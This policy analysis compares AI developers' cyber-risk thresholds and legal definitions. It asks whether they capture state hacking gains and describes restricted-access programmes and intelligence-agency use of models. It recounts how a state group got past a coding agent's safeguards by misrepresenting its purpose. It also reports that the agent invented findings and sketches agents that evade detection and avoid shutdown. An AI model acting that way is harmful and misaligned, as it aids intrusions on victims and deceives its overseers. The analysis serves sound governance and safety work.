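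Meta defines dangerous outcomes instead of abilities. In one, an automated attack takes over a fully updated company network that follows best practice. In another, a model finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and repair them. This second outcome depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a dangerous model might become tolerable if repairs got faster. The third outcome is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which need not involve breaking into a computer.

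| Threshold | Capability described | Assumed attacker | Harm feared | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating them | A malicious user of unstated skill, or the model itself | Many more attacks of existing kinds; loss of OpenAI's ability to monitor its models | Tighter security, misuse safeguards before release, and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
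| OpenAI, Critical | Exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or planning and running new kinds of attack | "Unilateral actors", or the model itself | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Anyone the model helps | Severe harm, of no stated kind | A review of the case for safety before general release |
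| Anthropic, cyber operations (before version 3) | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated destructive attacks | Unstated | Destruction and large, hidden intrusions | More testing, with restricted or phased release as options |
| Meta, cyber outcomes (2025 framework) | Enabling one of three harmful outcomes | Unstated | Takeover of a well-protected company, zero-day attacks that outrun repairs, or mass fraud | No release if the model helps significantly; a halt if it makes the outcome possible where nothing else does |

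### Where the firms agree

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly treat a model as dangerous if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every firm also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of dangerous capability, and several refer to well-protected targets. The Forum describes this as part of an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community, but its report is based on discussions among its members, so it is better evidence of the companies' views than of the whole profession's.

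Firms also agree less than they appear to. They write that uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how much that is, and they have no shared standard for a well-protected system. Two firms could therefore test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. Firms also have not settled whether to worry more about a small improvement for thousands of novices or a large one for a single capable attacker.

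Most thresholds leave out skilled, well-funded attackers, many of whom work for governments. The Forum suggests that these attackers may get less immediate value from AI tools than beginners do and may pay more attention to international norms. The point about value was reasonable while models trailed expert teams, but the Forum made it more than six months before OpenAI rated a model Critical. The point about norms is weaker, given the NotPetya attack and the Bybit theft.

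Microsoft is a partial exception. Its highest level applies when a model provides uplift to a low-skilled attacker, but also when it enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets. That description fits an intelligence agency, though Microsoft does not name one. Amazon's threshold, which involves an attacker with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, is closer to the usual pattern.

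### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers have started to define the same danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 response to the European and Californian rules, uses a very similar definition. The definition covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems, to which a model could contribute by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the impact. The part about impact is broader than most company thresholds, since a model could meet it by helping experts do more damage.

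The AI Act excludes much government hacking from its scope. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. A system built only for an intelligence agency would therefore fall outside the Act, but the developer of a model on public sale still has duties under the Act even if an army also buys it.

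California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The law's cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a break-in that a criminal closely directed. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an American agency's authorised operation could cause damage on this scale without counting as a catastrophic risk. This exemption does not extend to foreign agencies.

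These exclusions probably reflect limits on jurisdiction more than a view that government hacking is safe. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and California has little power to regulate federal agencies. Companies face no such limits when they write their own thresholds. OpenAI treats the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an application of its existing approach to the new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, with internal practices that go beyond the law.

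### Why the frameworks concentrate on misuse

The frameworks set out the misuse approach without explaining why the companies chose it, so any account of their motives is partly inference. OpenAI lists three kinds of protection against malicious users: model refusals, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. A company can use these on its customers, but they are much less useful against a government that has legal authority over the company. Developers probably wrote rules for the dangers they could do something about.

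*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a related reason to think misuse is manageable. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, and small abuses will probably come to light before large ones. This is plausible for criminals who extort many victims, but less convincing for a spy who wants one set of files and tries to avoid detection.

OpenAI's method also leads it to focus on novices. The company tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not have brought it about with the tools of 2021. A novice who gains the ability to shut down a power company clearly meets this test, while a leading intelligence agency could already do much of what OpenAI fears. States can also meet the test, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI changes its scale or cost. But a novice's improvement is much easier to demonstrate, because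 novices start with almost no ability and states keep theirs secret.

The political explanation is harder to prove. A company can condemn criminals with little objection, but naming its own government as a threat would mean accusing a customer and a regulator. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI includes the US government among the bodies whose feedback it may use when deciding which dangers to track. An official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House of its plan to delay Astra. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divided the users of cyber-capable AI into defenders and malicious actors and urged governments to help the defenders. None of this shows that a developer left its home state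 out of a threshold to protect a contract.

Developers treat some states as attackers, as Anthropic did after the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, but approved government use is harder to classify. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious actors using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. An agency working under a contract with OpenAI fits neither pathway, unless OpenAI decides that the agency is malicious.

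## Do cyber thresholds pick out the capability that states want?

No developer wrote its cyber threshold to measure the power of states. The thresholds might do so anyway, because some of the abilities they describe are ones that governments already pay for. The argument runs like this:

1. The upper cyber thresholds describe a model that finds and exploits zero-days in hardened systems, or that carries out whole operations.
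2. States pay for people and products that do these things.
3. States are short of both, so a model that did the work would relieve a real shortage.
4. Therefore a model that crosses an upper threshold has power-relevant capability, meaning capability that helps an organisation spy on, disable or coerce others who would otherwise be able to resist it.

The argument works well for zero-days but much less well for what happens after a break-in. It also doesn't account for scale, since a large agency might most value being able to do far more of what it can already do.

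### What the thresholds describe and what states buy

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level fits the argument closely, since its two conditions are finding zero-days and running whole operations. Microsoft's highest level also covers help for a well-funded expert. Magic, a developer of coding models, comes closest to describing espionage. Its policy counts a model as dangerous if it cuts an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, and also lists access to a major government's classified information. Magic probably had espionage in mind, since few criminals have much use for classified files.

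Other thresholds are harder to classify. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker. Jackson and colleagues count Google DeepMind among the firms concerned with highly skilled attackers, although the company's definition doesn't specify a skill level. The argument's starting point holds for only some developers.

Most of the zero-days that Google could tie to a type of user in 2025 served governments, or probably did, which is good evidence that states pay for them. The tests behind OpenAI's Critical rating also resemble the work of a spyware firm. To take over a phone, such a firm often needs one exploit that runs code in the browser, another that escapes the browser's sandbox, and a third that takes control of the operating system. OpenAI reported something similar to each for GPT-6 Astra, but did not say that Astra had joined them into one working attack or that the target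 was a phone. Even so, spyware firms employ specialists for each of these jobs, so in this case the threshold does seem to mark something governments want.

But states also do a lot of hacking that requires nothing so rare. Volt Typhoon, for example, relied on ordinary administrative tools. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He expected attackers to cause this rise by finding and exploiting long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, and he thought China was the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

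RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that Horne said about 75% were believed to be state-linked. The NCSC does not handle every attack, so the share across all incidents could be quite different. A model that quickly found thousands of unpatched systems could help state hackers a great deal without discovering any zero-days, and it might stay below every upper threshold.

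### Whether skilled labour is the shortage

Slayton and Smeets both give reasons to think that skilled people are the hardest resource for states to supply. Some of those people look for flaws. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that finding a single zero-day can take months of expert research. If a model could find one in days, an agency could stockpile more exploits or give its experts other work.

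Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways in which AI can help an attacker. Capability uplift improves the attacker's skills, so that more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the speed and number of attacks. A novice needs capability uplift to do anything, while an agency full of experts would benefit mainly from throughput uplift. The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early Google model that solved only 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that AI mostly added speed and scale. Models have become much better since then, so this may no longer be true of the best ones.

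A model adds throughput only if it takes over the work that was holding the attacker back. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives phishing as a case where a model apparently did not. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone could write, at almost no cost, fluent emails that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Yet the FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. The supply of web addresses seems to have limited attackers more than the quality of their writing did. An agency might similarly have plenty of exploits but too few linguists, or lawyers who can review only a few operations a month.

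The best public evidence that AI can save states labour comes from a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, run by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The operators built software that passed jobs to Anthropic's coding agent and got past its safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the agent found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity.

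Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. If people do only the remaining 10–20%, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. These figures are upper limits because, beyond the tactical work, people still have to choose the targets, approve the risk and decide what to do with the results.

The campaign achieved much less. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work. If checking raised the human share of the work from 10% to 20%, a tenfold gain would fall to fivefold. The tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, which suggests that the operators gained more in volume than in new kinds of attack. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see what happened on its own service but not what the operators did with the stolen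 data. *Sovereign by necessity* generally treats such disclosures with caution, suggesting that AI companies publicise their models' dangers partly to attract attention and investment.

Anthropic classed the campaign as misuse, although the user was a state. It also classed as misuse a 2025 case, described by Jackson and colleagues, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. The model's actions look similar in the two cases, but the users can put stolen files to different uses. A criminal can sell them or charge for their return, while an intelligence agency can use a rival government's files in negotiations or to plan further spying. A capability threshold cannot capture this difference because it applies to the model, not the user.

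### What simulated attacks measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built practice networks to find out whether a model can complete an entire attack. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

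In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers what was then Anthropic's most capable model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It later completed all the steps in 6 of 10 runs, consistent with the six or seven in ten that *Sovereign by necessity* gives for the strongest closed models in July.

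An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each run has a 30% chance of success, as three successes in ten suggest, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A state can easily afford ten runs. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

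This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might lead the owner to change every password. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of whether it could sabotage machinery.

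AISI later built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A skilled employee would cost far more for the same hours, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model can save an attacker money on expert work.

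Zero Energy is still easier to break into than many networks a spy would target. Its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to suspicious activity. The models only had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. A misconfigured router also let them reach internal services that should have required a break-in first.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for technical skill, since a model could do better with better software around it, a larger budget or a human partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests found. But a model's ability at espionage could be lower than the results suggest, because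 remaining unnoticed may matter more there than speed. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### How the tests compare with Smeets's five requirements

The thresholds and tests cover exploits better than they cover Smeets's other four requirements (people, tools, infrastructure and organisation). OpenAI ran its own browser tests of Astra, and the security firm Irregular tested the model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are close to the work governments pay exploit developers to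 do.

A spy who wants a particular minister's messages can't move on to an easier victim, as most criminals can. He has to find out which phone the minister uses and get an exploit onto it, perhaps with help from someone in the ministry. AISI's network tests start after the attacker has got in. AISI's comments on Zero Energy, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, list getting in among the barriers that a real attacker would still face. A high score therefore shows that a model can do damage inside some networks, but not that it can get into a chosen one.

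The coverage of tools is patchier. A model that completes The Last Ones has to move between computers and take control of them, which is a large part of what attack tools do, but the main gap is staying hidden. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges that its 50 hacking challenges did not test attacks on hardened real targets or persistence, which means keeping access over time. Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that tests often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Irregular has since included evasion among its short tasks, but a short task can't show whether a model could stay in a network for five years, as Volt Typhoon did in some cases. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the NCSC thought in March 2026 that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. That is a much bigger problem for a spy than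 for a ransomware gang that plans to announce itself anyway.

Cyber thresholds focus on hacking, but an agency also needs staff to read what its hackers steal, and ordinary language models are already good at translating and summarising. Rodriguez and colleagues found that people had asked AI to help identify sensitive documents in large stores of data, and GTG-1002 used its agent for similar work. A government that had hacked thousands of phones could use a model to read the messages even if that model had failed every hacking test. No cyber threshold would cover this ability, although it might help domestic surveillance more than another zero-day would.

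Tests usually give the model a computer to attack from, so it does not have to rent servers under a false name or conceal who is paying for them. Developers have some reason to worry about a model that could do all of this alone. In March 2026 a group of researchers argued that autonomous agents might eventually match sophisticated criminal groups and possibly even intelligence agencies. Such an agent could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides hacking, it would have to run its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid being shut down, and adapt as defenders responded. The researchers extrapolated recent trends in test results and gave 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when this could happen.

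Zero Energy makes the hacking part of that forecast look less remote, but it did not test most of the other abilities. The trends also came from software and hacking tasks, so they may not predict well how soon a model could manage secret finances. More importantly, a state does not need a model to do these things, because an intelligence agency already has servers, money and staff. A much less independent model could therefore be useful to it. A threshold that requires full independence is too high for judging what an agency could gain, though it is sensible for judging the danger of a runaway model.

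The tests barely cover Smeets's last requirement, organisation. OpenAI's Critical level includes planning an attack from a high-level goal, which is some of what a manager does. But someone still has to decide, for example, whether to spy on an ally, and states, unlike criminals, have people with the legal authority to make such decisions. Even if a state and a criminal group used the same model equally well, the state could do more with the results, because it could combine them with diplomacy, arrests or military force.

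### A worked example

A hypothetical model helps both novices and an intelligence agency. Novices working without the model fail in all 100 of their attempts to break into a practice network, but with it they succeed in five of 100. The agency's 40 specialists run 200 operations a year without the model and 2,000 with it.

| User | Without the model | With the model | Result of a novice uplift test |
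|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 successes in 100 attempts | 5 successes in 100 attempts | A gain of 5 percentage points |
| Agency with 40 specialists | 200 operations a year | 2,000 operations a year | Nothing, because no specialist takes part |

A test of novice uplift compares beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. It would correctly record the increase from 0 to 5 in 100 but miss the agency's 1,800 extra operations a year, because it does not test experts or measure how much work they can get through.

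Adding experts to the tests would not be enough if the testers measured only success rates. Suppose that the agency's specialists succeed in 80 of 100 attempts with or without the model, but the model cuts the work on each operation from 50 working days to five. Their measured uplift would be zero, even though they had become ten times as productive. If the agency has 40 specialists who each work 250 days a year, they could attempt 2,000 operations a year instead of 200. The testers would have to record time to detect this gain.

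OpenAI once considered a measure that might have caught the agency's gain. Jackson and colleagues point out that under a 2023 draft of its framework, a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the measure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why. Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in costs would also catch the gain if the savings came from finding zero-days or attacking critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues think that firms may underestimate risk because their tests do not account enough for expert attackers. The agency's case supports that criticism, which also applies to some independent tests, since AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a human attacker.

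A tenfold increase is a high estimate. An agency might not have enough worthwhile targets for 2,000 operations, or enough people to approve them. More operations would also give defenders more chances to discover its exploits, as Maschmeyer's trade-off implies, unless the model also made the hackers more careful. An increase from 200 to 500 might be more realistic, and the novice test would miss that too.

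The example also doesn't show that agencies matter more than novices. If 100,000 novices each made one attempt with the same 5% success rate, they would succeed 5,000 times. Most of those break-ins would probably do little damage, but a few might close a hospital. Developers have good reason to measure what novices can do, but it is a mistake to assume that the same number measures what a trained workforce could gain.

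### When a threshold comes too early or too late

OpenAI's lower level, High, may be a better guide than Critical to what a large agency could do with a model. High applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which is a fair description of what the agency in the example gains. For zero-days, Critical requires a model that works without human intervention, which an agency with 40 specialists does not need.

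Even OpenAI's High threshold may come too late to mark when a model becomes useful to states. GTG-1002 was using AI for most of its tactical work by September 2025, about five months before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. The comparison is loose, because the hackers used another company's model and achieved little. Still, it suggests that states can start to benefit before a model is reliable enough to cross a threshold based on what it can do alone, since skilled operators can discard false findings and take over when the model gets stuck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect politically motivated attackers, including states, to adopt AI when it lets them pursue many targets at once, which does not require the model to be better than their own staff.

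A model can cross a threshold written around novices before it is much use to the leading agencies. One that helps an undergraduate find valuable vulnerabilities may cross Amazon's threshold while adding little to what those agencies can already do. A poorer state with a handful of trained hackers could gain much more. The NCSC expected AI tools to give a wider range of states access to intrusion capability by 2027, so a threshold that seems early for the US or China might be about right for a government that now has to rent its spyware.

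The power a state gains from a model also depends on who else has it. An agency that alone can search a rival's software for zero-days has an advantage, but that advantage may disappear if the rival can run the same search first and repair what it finds, even though the model's test score has not changed. A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI predicts that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to whatever AI does not yet do well, such as niche skills, operations against physical machinery, and the use of insiders. Large intelligence agencies are well placed in all of these areas.

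Developers could measure more of what an agency gains by hiring former government hackers, giving half of them the model, and setting them all to work on a network with live defenders. They could record successes, the hours spent on each operation, the alarms set off, and how long each intruder stayed hidden. Such a test would be expensive, and an agency's real output without the model would remain secret. But it would give some idea of how much more a trained team could do with the model, which developers can't learn from a novice's success rate or a model's score on an undefended network.

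## Who can use a model that is withheld for its cyber capability?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest hacking models, or the hacking functions of those models, from the public and shared them with selected outsiders. The two companies have published a good deal about the firms and civilian agencies they chose, but much less about intelligence agencies. Most of what is publicly known about American intelligence agencies' access comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

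### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for sharing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners. Most are large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use.

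The partners were to find and fix flaws in software that many people depend on. Anthropic expected them to scan their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the computers on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, so at this stage its main protection was choosing who could use the model.

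On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of initial partners at roughly 50, which brought the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria favour the makers of widely used software. A small country's foreign ministry would rank low, although a spy might value its files more than a water company's.

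Some of the new users were public bodies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

Access to the next version, Mythos 5, was less steady. A US export directive suspended it in June, and selected organisations regained access later that month with the government's permission, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. In August Anthropic extended Mythos 5's cyber functions to more defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A Korean forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), which is a weak source, claims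 that until October only some verified American organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1. If so, foreign members had fallen a version behind.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the company's other models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work and that approved users get fewer blocks, depending on their tier. Defense Access covers tasks such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Existing Glasswing members were to move into Specialized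 Access.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is fairly open and includes Mythos. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The review for Specialized Access takes much longer, and Anthropic conducts it with the US government. A European company that tests power grids therefore has to pass a review in which a foreign government takes part.

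Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can apply for Red Team Access. They must name the team and its leader, give evidence of their skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test in advance. An operation against a foreign ministry could not honestly meet that last condition. But some agencies both protect networks and break into them, and their defensive staff could qualify. Anthropic allows up to 75 users in this tier. It generally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations.

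### OpenAI's Daybreak

In April 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. It also briefed state governments and members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies.

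By August OpenAI was running a larger programme called Daybreak, and on 10 August it introduced two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with fewer of the safeguards that block security work. Daybreak Red provides specialised models for vulnerability research, checking that exploits work and testing security. The newest of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out a few days after OpenAI delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been complaining about how often AI models refused their requests.

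OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their accounts and makes them promise to do only authorised work. Both individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, but Anthropic admits only organisations to its equivalent.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group of "alpha testers". Just before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that these testers had full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson described them as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to Fortune, they included the US government and some companies in OpenAI's trusted-access scheme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Daybreak members got the model first when the rollout began on 3 September, and that paying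 customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI planned to widen access to the strongest cyber functions through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without adding too much risk.

OpenAI says more about its allied users. Its page on work with governments lists NATO's Communications and Information Agency, ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to find and repair flaws in civilian systems. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a month, so its access is more than a trial. OpenAI does not say which of these agencies can use its most permissive models.

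Nearly all the work OpenAI describes for these agencies is defensive. A possible exception is Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise organised by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Participants used Daybreak while building and running AI agents for "cyber operations", but OpenAI does not say whether the agents attacked, defended or did both.

### How much the tiers unlock

Both companies have published tests that give some idea of what an approved user gains. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

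| Level of access | Anthropic: attacks completed, out of 50 attempts | OpenAI: advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 1.5% |
| Defense Access, or Daybreak Blue | 4 | 2.0% |
| Red Team Access, or Daybreak Red | 34 | 95.0% |

The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic used one model throughout, while OpenAI's first two figures are for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and its last is for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A model can also agree to a request and then do it badly. But in both cases nearly all of the increase comes at the tier meant for offensive testing. Someone in the lowest tier can get a lot of help with defence and still be unable to run most attacks from start to finish. The total number of approved users is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold the offensive capability. The membership of the upper tiers would be a better guide, but neither company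 has named all the organisations it has let in.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence and also helps protect sensitive American ones. It could use Mythos for either job, so evidence that the agency has the model does not show how the agency uses it.

The first report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview came in April, in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, which cited two unnamed sources. One of them said that other parts of the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, were using it too. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, but noted that other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

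In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's full headline describes operations "against China and Iran", but its article only says that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Semafor carried the same claim, as did Ferreira (2026) in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Both attribute it to other reporting, so neither is independent confirmation.

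The evidence for NSA access is fairly good. Besides Axios' two sources, DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*) reports that parts of the agency lost the model in June after the White House imposed limits, which implies that they had it before.

The evidence about purpose is much weaker. Across governments, defensive use is better documented than offensive use, because OpenAI names agencies and describes their work. The gap is smaller for the NSA. The evidence that it uses Mythos defensively comes partly from what other organisations do with the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) also supports defensive use, since the event in its headline, if reported correctly, was probably a test of the agency's own defences. The evidence for offensive use is a single newspaper report, though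 a specific one. Offensive use seems likely given the NSA's job, but neither the agency nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it.

Even purely defensive use could help the NSA's hackers, because a flaw the agency's staff found in their own copy of a common program would also exist on Chinese and Iranian computers running the same version.

### Slower access for CISA, a side door for Britain

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American power plants, banks and civilian government networks. The reasoning behind Glasswing implies that CISA should have been among the first users. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed the agency on Mythos Preview by the time of the launch. Two weeks later, CISA still could not use the model, although other government agencies were already using it, according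 to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). According to these reports, CISA, which helps defend civilian infrastructure, waited about two months for a model that the NSA was using by April. CPO Magazine later cited an unnamed insider who said a CISA team was scanning government software with Mythos.

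None of this establishes who caused the delay. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agency technology leaders said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use Mythos. CISA had also lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and President Trump wanted to cut it further. But a smaller agency can still open an account, so the missing guidance is probably the better explanation.

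American state and local governments had even less access. StateScoop reports that Anthropic's $15 million programme for them offers credits for its public models and is separate from Glasswing. OpenAI has gone further in one respect, by opening its expanded government offer, which includes GPT-6 Astra, to what it says is a public-sector workforce of about 23 million people, though that does not mean they can all use the functions it reserves for testers. Access within "the home state" therefore ranges from an intelligence agency with Anthropic's engineers on site to a town council with the public version.

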